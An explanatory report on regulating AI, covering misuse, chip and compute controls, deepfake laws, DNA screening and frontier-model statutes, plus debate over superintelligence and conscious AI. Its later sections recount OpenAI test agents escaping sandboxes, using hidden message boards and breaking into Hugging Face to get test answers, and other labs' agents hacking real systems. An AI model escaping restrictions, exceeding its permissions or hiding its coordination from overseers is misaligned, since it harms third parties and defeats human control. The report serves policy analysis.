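# Can governments regulate AI to prevent abuse by bad actors or the development of sapient systems?

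## What are governments being asked to prevent?

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to machine systems that do work ordinarily requiring human intelligence, such as translating a text, writing computer code or planning a journey. For decades, most AI systems could do only one job, such as playing chess. Today's political argument centres on general-purpose systems. A single one can draft a contract, look for flaws in a web server and explain a chemistry experiment, because its makers trained it on an enormous range of text, images and code. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Few companies can afford to build one, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, puts the number of people using the leading systems each week at 700 million or more.

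Calls to regulate these models pursue separate aims, and a law that serves one may do nothing for another.

The most familiar aim is to stop misuse, in which a person, group or state deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues document that criminals already use AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images. Hackers with links to governments also use it in their operations. In 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop a biological weapon. Safeguards are the refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits a developer uses to try to stop a model from helping with harm. Misuse is hard to legislate against because AI is a dual-use technology, meaning it has both valuable civilian uses and seriously harmful ones. For example, the ability to find weak points in a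 program can help an engineer repair them or a thief break in.

Other campaigners want governments to stop anyone from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most kinds of intellectual work, or superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Definitions of AGI differ, and some bills define superintelligence more broadly. The main fear is loss of control, meaning an AI system acting against its operators' instructions in ways they cannot reliably stop. Bengio and colleagues use the term only for a more serious case, in which systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear path to regaining it. Either kind of loss of control could happen even if the company that trains the system means well and breaks no existing law, so a rule against this danger has to restrict building the system as well as using it.

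A smaller group, mostly philosophers, worries about creating AI with experiences of its own. Thomas Metzinger argues that conscious AI might be able to suffer, and that because people can copy such systems and run them at high speed, the suffering could be on an unprecedented scale. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán et al., 2026), a study of AI consciousness by a team largely from Google DeepMind, discusses both this argument and the opposite error. If people treat AI systems as conscious when they are not, they may divert money and rights from humans and animals, and giving AI political rights could make it harder to monitor the systems or use deception to test them. A government might therefore want to prevent AI that merely seems conscious, to protect its own citizens.

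On 4 December 2026, the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* reported that frontier models had carried out unauthorised cyberattacks and that 64% of Americans in a September poll thought AI had been developing "too fast". It also reported that Democrats planned to set limits once they took over Congress in the new year. Proposals at the time ranged from federal safety standards to a permanent ban on superintelligence.

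### The two readings of "sapient"

People use the word "sapient" for both very intelligent AI and conscious AI. In their philosophical essay *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky define sentience as the capacity for experience, such as the ability to feel pain, and sapience as a set of capacities that go with higher intelligence, such as self-awareness and responsiveness to reasons. By that definition, a sapient machine is primarily a capable one. But it might also have to be conscious, because "self-awareness" could mean either that a system keeps an accurate model of its own state, which a program could do, or that it experiences being itself.

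"Consciousness" and "sentience" are also used inconsistently. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), uses both to mean roughly the same thing, subjective experience. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act on their own, reserves "sentience" for experience that feels good or bad, such as pleasure and suffering. The narrower meaning is more useful for law, because suffering is what most people would want to prevent. This report therefore uses "consciousness" to mean having subjective experience and "sentience" to mean the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. It uses "sapience" to mean human-like understanding and judgement, and notes, where it matters, whether a speaker means intelligence or experience.

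Intelligence and conscious experience can each exist without the other. Chandaria and colleagues describe intelligence as a matter of doing and consciousness as a matter of being. A machine might solve hard problems and handle unfamiliar situations without experiencing anything, while a simple organism, or a person in a drugged stupor, might have vivid experiences and do very little. *Artificial Consciousness as Interface Representation* (2025) draws a starker contrast between a superintelligent machine and a "locked-in" brain organoid, a small clump of lab-grown brain tissue with no way to act on the world.

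A law that bans AI systems based on their ability would still allow a system that can suffer but isn't very intelligent, while a ban based on experience would miss a superintelligence that feels nothing. The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September 2026 is based on ability. According to the Associated Press article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, it defines superintelligence by cognitive ability or by the capacity to destroy or disempower humanity, so it would not cover a machine with the mind of a mouse. Bostrom and Yudkowsky would still object to hurting that machine, because they hold that any system able to feel pain has some moral claim on people. They also hold that a system that can feel pain and has adult human intelligence would have the same claim as a person.

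The gap between general AI and conscious AI may be narrower in practice than the definitions suggest. Chandaria and colleagues point out that several features theories of consciousness look for would also benefit general intelligence, including a model of the world, a model of oneself and the ability to monitor one's own thinking. For example, a system that can notice when it is struggling and change its approach copes better with new problems. If they are right, limiting general AI would also make conscious AI less likely, even if nobody had settled what consciousness is. But they call this the most speculative part of their study and concede that some of the evidence may be circular, because people judge which animals are conscious partly by how clever the animals seem. Other theories tie experience to a living body with something at stake, and on those theories developers could keep making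 a machine more intelligent without it ever feeling anything. The overlap therefore gives governments some reason to expect that a ban on general AI would also hinder conscious AI, but not enough to rely on it.

### From chips to users

Several parties handle a frontier model before anyone can use or misuse it, and a government could intervene at each stage.

Developers train AI models on graphics processing units and similar chips, which carry out many calculations at once. A government can require chip designers, manufacturers and resellers to obtain a licence to sell or export the most advanced chips, or to record who bought them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes making access to the latest chips conditional on joining a regulatory scheme, so that the companies with the most to gain from the chips would have a reason to accept the rules.

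The chips go into data centres, which some AI developers own and others rent from cloud companies. A law could require operators to report big installations or to check who their customers are, as banks must under money-laundering rules. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments might supervise AI in use, explains that such checks suit training better than everyday use, because a company training a large model is an identifiable customer with a job lasting weeks, while everyday use consists of a great many small requests, many of them sent by other programs.

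The next stage is the training run. A model is a network of simple calculating units, and its weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections between them. During training, the computer shows the network billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights slightly whenever the output is wrong. According to Bengio and colleagues, the main phase takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In a shorter phase that follows, the developer refines the model for particular tasks and trains it to refuse harmful requests. A law aimed at this stage would bind the developer, requiring it to notify the authorities, test for dangerous abilities, obtain a licence or stay below a limit.

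Governments often use training compute to define which AI training runs a law covers. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or ban applies. A common threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP. A chip performing a thousand trillion operations a second would take more than 3,000 years to reach it, while 50,000 such chips running together nonstop would take about 23 days.

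The count is useful because a developer can estimate it before the run begins, and a rule based on it would exempt almost everyone outside frontier development. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* estimates that only a few companies can carry out frontier runs, each once or twice a year. But the count is a proxy for ability and danger, which the law is meant to address, and it is becoming less accurate. Bengio and colleagues found that recent gains came increasingly from the refining phase and from letting a finished model calculate for longer before it answers. Developers can also train a small model on a stronger one's answers, a method called distillation, which gives the small model much of the stronger one's ability with far less arithmetic.

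The training run produces a file of weights. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. A thief could use it without the developer's filters or monitoring, and could retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025, but they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the best-resourced attackers. Security standards for weights would bind developers and anyone who stores the files for them.

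Companies use many AI models internally before any customer sees them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Staff may use versions that comply with any request, and may let them read private code or launch new training runs. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with little or no human involvement, would also begin at this stage if it happened. A law that takes effect only when a product reaches the market does not cover internal deployment, and outsiders have few ways of learning what happens during it. A government could require developers to test models before internal use and to report what they use them for.

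Developers release models to the public in two main ways. With hosted access, the weights stay on computers that the developer or its cloud partner controls, and users send requests through a website or an interface for other software. The developer can filter answers, watch for suspicious patterns, close accounts and correct faults for everyone at once. A government can require any of these measures and extend the duties to businesses that build products on the model. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights. This lets a hospital keep its records on its own machines or a university adapt the model to a neglected language, but it also lets users remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Rules for open-weight models therefore apply mainly to the developer before release and to the websites that host copies afterwards.

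Last is the user, whom ordinary criminal law already covers. Fraud with an AI system is still fraud.

Action at this final stage can only help prevent misuse. A superhuman system might escape its operators' control while still inside the company, and a system that could suffer would do so in the laboratory, before it reached any customers. Preventing those outcomes requires action on chips, data centres, training runs or internal use.

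### What "prevent" can mean

A government can quickly make an act illegal, and doing so settles who is to blame. But a law by itself deters only people who fear punishment and whom the courts can reach. Almost every country outlaws fraud, for example, but it is still common in nearly all of them.

Regulation can also make misuse rarer or slower by raising the money, skill or risk it takes. For example, Bengio and colleagues note that when a large hosting site deletes an open-weight model, many casual wrongdoers meet a significant barrier, while a motivated one finds a copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere. The motivated person's success shows that the rule did not make misuse impossible, but not how much misuse it stopped, though critics often cite such cases as proof that a rule has failed.

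To make an act impossible, a government has to withhold something it requires, such as the many advanced chips needed to train a frontier model. This usually stops only some people, and only for a time. An individual cannot afford a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars today, but distillation makes it cheaper to imitate a strong model, and methods of spreading a run over several data centres reduce the need for one large site. A rival state may be able to afford the run anyway. Stopping it would take an agreement and verification, which is how each party checks that the other is complying.

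How much prevention is enough depends on the harm. A law that halves the number of AI-written scams does a great deal of good. Partial prevention would also help if machines can suffer, since fewer copies of a suffering system would mean less suffering. Those who want superintelligence banned argue that it is different because we might not recover from a single failure. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compared the companies' pursuit of superintelligence to Russian roulette in comments to the Associated Press. If he is right, a law that makes such projects rarer or slower only delays the danger. Some campaigners want that delay. Phil Aroneanu, whose group Irreplaceable seeks a halt to all frontier development, argues that a pause would let Congress, which moves slowly, write better law.

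## Can laws stop people from using AI to do harm?

People already use AI to commit crimes, but it helps much more with some crimes than with others. The evidence is strongest for hacking, because AI companies can watch attacks happen on their own systems. For biological weapons, the best public evidence is a laboratory trial in which AI made little measurable difference to beginners. Governments can punish offenders, control who may use the most dangerous capabilities, or guard the materials an offender would still need even with AI's advice.

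### How much AI helps wrongdoers

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, noticed a hacking operation running on its own service. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, while Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one sequence Claude worked for one to four hours while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving.

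This is good evidence that AI can do most of the work in a real espionage campaign. It isn't evidence that an amateur could have run one, because the group was well resourced and had built its own software to coordinate many copies of Claude. The operators also had to check the model's results, which sometimes included passwords that didn't work or supposed secrets that were already public. The account comes from a single company, which could see only the use of its own product and did not name the victims.

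Less capable attackers soon adopted the same method. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, some of them run by lone individuals. In one, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so we can't infer from them how common such attacks are. Anthropic separately studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but that number depends partly on how hard the company looked.

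On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Six days later, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that the agency had received more reports of such attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He gave no breakdown (IBTimes UK, 2026, *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*), and it is hard to know how much the comparison means without the underlying numbers. Victims may also have become quicker to suspect AI. For scale, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks of every kind in the year to August 2026, 80 of them nationally significant (ITPro, *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*).

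The NCSC also said that attackers were not exploiting new weaknesses and that their tools did not let them do anything a typical attacker couldn't. AI had made familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

Burnham was speaking a few days after an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays Britain's state pension and most working-age benefits. The department took online services down as a precaution, but payments continued. According to *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026), Burnham first told MPs that the "speed and nature" of the activity indicated the use of AI tools, then said in the same answer that the government was "confirming" it. Downing Street made only the first, weaker claim. The government has not identified a suspect, the AI tools or the agency that made the assessment. *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat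 Fears* (IBTimes UK, 2026) warns readers not to mistake the assessment for a completed forensic finding. Speed alone is weak evidence of AI use, since hackers were automating attacks long before today's AI existed.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work relevant to biological weapons. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five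 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

That gap is far too small to suggest that AI made people perform worse, but the trial can't rule out that AI helped. Far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had expected, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks. Pooling the results from all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (a hindrance) to 2.62 times (a large benefit). People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures, and they successfully grew cells about six days sooner. Yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

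The trial is therefore evidence that mid-2025 models could not quickly turn a beginner into a competent virologist. Developers have released much more capable models since, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. They also supplied the laboratory, the equipment and the DNA, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

### Punishing the offender

Because ordinary criminal law already covers hacking, fraud, blackmail and making biological weapons, new criminal laws on AI have mostly filled gaps. The clearest gap was fake sexual images of real people. Many older laws on intimate images didn't cover these fakes because the pictures didn't show the victim's actual body.

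The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without their consent, including an image made with AI. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. Threatening to publish such an image is also a crime. Since May 2026, websites and apps that host users' content have also had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission can take action against those that don't. The removal rule helps victims even if nobody finds the culprit. Civil-liberties groups object that the short deadline encourages sites to delete lawful material without checking the complaint. The Act also doesn't cover someone who makes a fake image of an adult and keeps it private.

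England and Wales go further. Sharing a fake intimate image without consent has been an offence there since January 2024, and creating one or asking someone else to create one has been an offence since February 2026. AI-made images of child abuse that look like photographs were already illegal. A bill that ministers introduced in 2025 proposed up to five years in prison for possessing, making or supplying an AI system designed to produce such images.

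The EU's newest rule mainly targets businesses. From 2 December 2026, its AI Act bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. A company that breaks one of the Act's bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't regulate people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so national criminal law has to deal with a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate. A separate EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to make sharing harmful sexual deepfakes a crime. The December ban is too recent to have an enforcement record.

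These laws work best against people who know their victims, sell what they make or are careless. The first person convicted under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, in April 2026, was an Ohio man who had harassed women he knew. In 2024, an English court jailed a Bolton man for 18 years after he used AI to turn photographs of real children into abuse images. Police caught him because he offered his services to an undercover officer. Some hackers make similar mistakes. One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates in Anthropic's 2026 report exposed his own server's address and the passwords to several of his tools.

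Most offenders face no such consequences. The charity Refuge found that only about 4% of intimate-image offences recorded by 24 police forces in England and Wales from January 2019 to July 2022 led to a charge. Most of those cases would have involved real photographs, where the victim often knows who took or received the picture. With AI, anyone who has a photograph from social media can make a fake, so victims lose that clue. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse images, counted 3,440 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 the year before, even though the law already banned them.

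The first difficulty with hacking is working out who did it. Investigators used to treat a sophisticated attack as a sign of a government or an experienced gang, but Anthropic says this is no longer reliable because AI gives individuals abilities that once took a skilled team. Criminals who use a hosted model do leave records with the company that runs it, and Anthropic could reconstruct much of the GTG-1002 operation from its own logs. But someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no such records with the developer.

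Even when investigators know who is responsible, they may not be able to arrest anyone. In March 2025 the US Justice Department charged 12 Chinese nationals, including two officers of China's Ministry of Public Security, over hacking campaigns, but had none of them in custody. Neither China nor Russia extradites its own citizens. Charges can still stop a suspect from travelling and make a government's conduct public, but they are unlikely to deter a spy acting on their government's orders.

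Longer prison sentences would do little to change this. Criminologists generally find that people respond more to the chance of being caught than to the severity of the punishment. Punishment after a biological attack would also come far too late. Laws against attempts and conspiracies let the police act earlier, but only if they learn about the plan.

### Deciding who gets access

Companies can prevent some misuse of AI by checking who their customers are. In 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began asking organisations for a government-issued identity document before they could build software on some of its advanced models. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, but it had not finalised the rule when the Biden administration left office a year later. Identity checks for AI in the United States have therefore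 depended largely on company policy.

Identity checks would have helped in some known cases but not others. The GTG-1002 operators told Claude they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms. A company that verified its customers' employers before allowing that kind of work could have tested the claim. But a suspected ShinyHunters affiliate spent about three weeks using an access key stolen from one of the victims, and an identity check would have confirmed that the account belonged to a genuine customer. The NCSC has also found attackers using cheap open-weight models and illegal resellers of access to hosted ones. Identity checks are therefore most useful against casual offenders, and companies still need to watch what accounts do after approving them.

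Identity checks also burden people who mean no harm. A dissident or a victim of domestic abuse may have good reasons not to hand over a passport before asking a question, and a company that stores millions of identity documents becomes an attractive target for hackers. Asking for identification only when a customer wants unusually dangerous capabilities would affect far fewer people.

Developers have started to restrict access to AI models that could be used for hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not offer Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, to the general public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to a group of large companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It wanted them to find and repair flaws before criminals had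 similar tools. OpenAI's Daybreak programme sorts users into tiers. Ordinary users get a model with the standard safeguards, verified defenders get one that refuses fewer security requests, and a smaller group gets the most permissive version for authorised testing.

Some evidence suggests that restricting access helps. In the period its 2026 report covers, Anthropic found malicious hacking only on its less capable models, and none on Mythos or Fable, two of its most capable. But Mythos and Fable were available for only part of that time, and the company can count only the misuse it detects. Outsiders can also get around restrictions. Within weeks of the Glasswing announcement, Anthropic was investigating a report that outsiders had gained access to Mythos Preview through a supplier's systems.

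Vetted access would not have prevented most of the attacks the NCSC described in November, because they exploited old weaknesses with tools anyone could get. Keeping the best models away from attackers matters more for undiscovered flaws, because a defender with early access can fix a flaw before attackers know it exists.

At present AI companies set the criteria for who counts as a defender, and no AI law in the United States, the EU or the UK entitles a security researcher to the restricted version of a model. Rejected applicants can use the ordinary version, try a competitor or run an open-weight model, which may be good enough for routine work. Organisations that never get as far as applying face a greater problem. A small hospital or a water company in a poor country may run the same vulnerable software as a bank but have no security team to apply for access. It benefits only if the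 approved companies find the flaws and publish fixes, and it then installs them.

Governments have more experience with this kind of decision than AI companies do. In England, for example, the police decide who may own a shotgun, and anyone they refuse can appeal to the Crown Court. A law on vetted AI access could require published criteria, reasons for each refusal and an independent appeal. That would make the system fairer, but it would also give the state a say in who may do security research, including research that might embarrass it.

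### Checking orders for DNA

Some misuse requires a physical step after the AI has given advice. A person who wanted to build a virus from its genetic sequence would need DNA, which most laboratories buy from companies that make it to order. Those companies can check each order before they fill it.

The company checks both the sequence ordered and the customer. Software compares the sequence with databases of sequences from dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. If it finds a match, a specialist examines whether the sequence is actually dangerous, since harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones. The company also asks customers who they are, where they work and whether they have a legitimate use for the material. A university laboratory that studies vaccines may well receive a sequence that the company would refuse to send to a private address. If the answers are unsatisfactory,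 the company can refuse the order and alert the authorities.

Many companies that sell synthetic genes screen orders voluntarily. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, follow a common screening procedure, and the group estimates that they account for about 80% of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity. Because screening is voluntary, a responsible company pays for checks that a less careful competitor can skip. A law requiring every seller to screen would remove that disadvantage.

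As of early 2026, the United States, the EU and the UK had not imposed such a duty. All three do have binding rules about the most dangerous material itself. For example, US laboratories must register before possessing certain viruses or genetic material that could produce them, and exporters in all three places need a licence to send genetic material from listed pathogens abroad. These rules give sellers a strong reason to screen, but they don't require a check on every order.

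A 2024 US policy told federally funded scientists to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen their orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. A bill that Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in early 2026 would direct the Commerce Department to write screening rules for the sellers. Britain published screening guidance in October 2024, but it is voluntary. The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, which the European Parliament and member states must approve before it becomes law.

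These arrangements have several gaps. A rule tied to federal grants doesn't cover privately funded buyers, and a voluntary code doesn't bind companies that never signed it. Some laboratories own benchtop machines that make DNA on site, so regulators would also have to impose duties on the machines' manufacturers. National laws have limited force against foreign sellers. And screening can't stop an attack that uses a poison or a naturally occurring germ, because the attacker doesn't need to order DNA.

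Screening still has an advantage over controls on AI. It works the same whether the buyer took advice from a hosted model, an open-weight model or a human expert. A government would also have to supervise only a limited number of companies instead of hundreds of millions of AI users. Hong and colleagues' results also suggest that laboratory work remained hard for beginners even when they had AI and all the materials. A law that makes the materials harder to get would add to that difficulty.

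Few other kinds of misuse can be stopped by controlling what people buy. Someone planning a chemical attack or a bombing has to buy ingredients, and many governments already regulate those sales. But a scammer, a hacker or someone making fake sexual images needs only a computer and an internet connection, so sellers have no suspicious purchase to refuse.

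## What must the makers of the most powerful models do by law, and has it worked?

Most laws on frontier models require the companies that build them to plan for disasters and to report them, and only some regulators can order a company to stop. In 2026, while developers were testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own, the agents broke into other organisations' computers. No regulator prevented any of the break-ins, and California officials concluded that their law didn't require a report of the best-known one.

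### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act has the broadest duties. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk", meaning a danger large enough to affect the whole EU market or public. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents. The duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to a model, order a company to reduce a risk and impose fines. It can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. The unit responsible had 36 people when these powers began, according to The Next Web.

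California's SB 53 mainly requires openness. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill sets no particular standard for these plans. A developer must explain whether and how it manages the risks, and then do what it said it would. Large developers must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services their assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

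A dispute in February 2026 showed a weakness in letting companies write their own plans. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards its plan called for. OpenAI said it believed it had complied. The Attorney General's office told Fortune (2026) that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the public could not tell whether anyone was checking the claim.

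New York's RAISE Act resembles California's SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of 15 days. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, SB 315. In California, Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in 2025 to have state-approved private bodies check developers' safety measures.

China regulates the AI services companies offer to the public. Since 2023, a company whose chatbot could influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before launch. The rules cover political content as well as safety, and they exempt research not offered to the public.

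| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Regulator and top penalty | Start | Can the regulator stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP | Test models, reduce serious risks, secure weights, report serious incidents | European Commission; 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | Yes, on the EU market |
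| California SB 53 | Developers using more than 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety plan, report critical incidents within 15 days | Attorney General; $1 million per violation | January 2026 | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers using more than 10²⁶ FLOP with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety plan, report incidents within 72 hours | Attorney General and a new state office; $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 | No |
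| China's generative AI measures | Companies offering generative AI to the public in mainland China | Assess security, register algorithms, control content | Cyberspace Administration of China and other ministries; fines under other laws | August 2023 | Yes, by suspending the service |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the fullest account of the July break-in, which the company caused. According to the paper, the trouble began in May, when OpenAI started training several research models it did not intend to release. It ran them in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) and in many cases cut off access to the internet and to other agents. On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents on an internal service that supplied software packages. Agents then used the service as a message board, and on 26 May one used it to reach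 the internet.

An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people who later handled the security response didn't understand how far it went. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert about the message board on 27 June, and on-call staff decided the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the board, and resumed its cybersecurity tests. By 8 July agents had found another way onto the internet and set up a new board.

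The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents looked for answers elsewhere, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online. Around 1,200 agents found the board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private collections of code.

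The attack did not improve the agents' scores. Most of them already had the right answers, but they had read about the test online and wrongly inferred that OpenAI's version would also check how they had found those answers. One agent described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized", but the attack continued.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. By then the agents had turned to OpenAI's own network, where they gained administrator control of a research cluster. OpenAI staff began investigating after a security alert on 19 July and linked the activity to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July. OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public the next day.

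Outsiders have checked only part of this account. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), though no law gave them a right to enter. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI could redact their report, but they wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted otherwise. METR has since called for independent investigations of such incidents, and The Decoder reports that METR expects a full one to take weeks or months.

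### Who had to be told

SB 53's duty to report applies only to a "critical safety incident". At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. This is because the law counts a developer's loss of control over a model only when it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the theft of a few files did far less than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can count without any injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The July agents arguably came close to that description, but the state didn't treat them that way.

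California's SB 53 partly covers models that companies have not released, although critics often say AI laws ignore them. The state's reporting form must ask whether an incident involved internal use of a frontier model, according to the statute's text as reproduced by Counsel Stack. SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in because nobody was hurt.

In Europe the gap for internal models is wider. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI never planned to sell the model mainly responsible for the break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part, which gives the European Commission a better argument that the Act applied. But the Commission did not gain its enforcement powers until three weeks after the break-in. It adopted the procedure for such cases, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), on 20 July,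 the day OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents.

Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission of the incidents before going public, according to The Financial Express. The timing is less clear in another case. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to send each other messages. OpenAI later filed an incident report, but the Commission would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Act requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay", and a code of practice that OpenAI signed allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Without the filing date, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met either standard.

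Other developers had similar incidents. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) says the models did not need to escape, apparently because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner had left them connected to the internet. Meta also said that its models had hacked real systems during testing before release. None of these incidents triggered California's law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Governments can also be slow to hear about incidents involving their own systems. An AI agent gained access to an Australian Medicare portal in June, but Australia did not receive the report until 10 September.

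Ordinary criminal law doesn't fit these cases well. The main US hacking statute punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. State officials have opened inquiries anyway. In August Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states asked the company to preserve its documents.

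No authority could have stopped the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, because even OpenAI didn't yet know its agents were responsible. If officials had learned in late May that agents were reaching the internet despite OpenAI's restrictions, or in early July that the agents had crashed an internal service, they could have asked OpenAI to suspend the tests until it understood why. But a law that didn't require OpenAI to report the break-in would not have required it to report these earlier warnings. No AI law in the United States or Britain would have let officials order a suspension.

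### How Washington took Fable 5 offline

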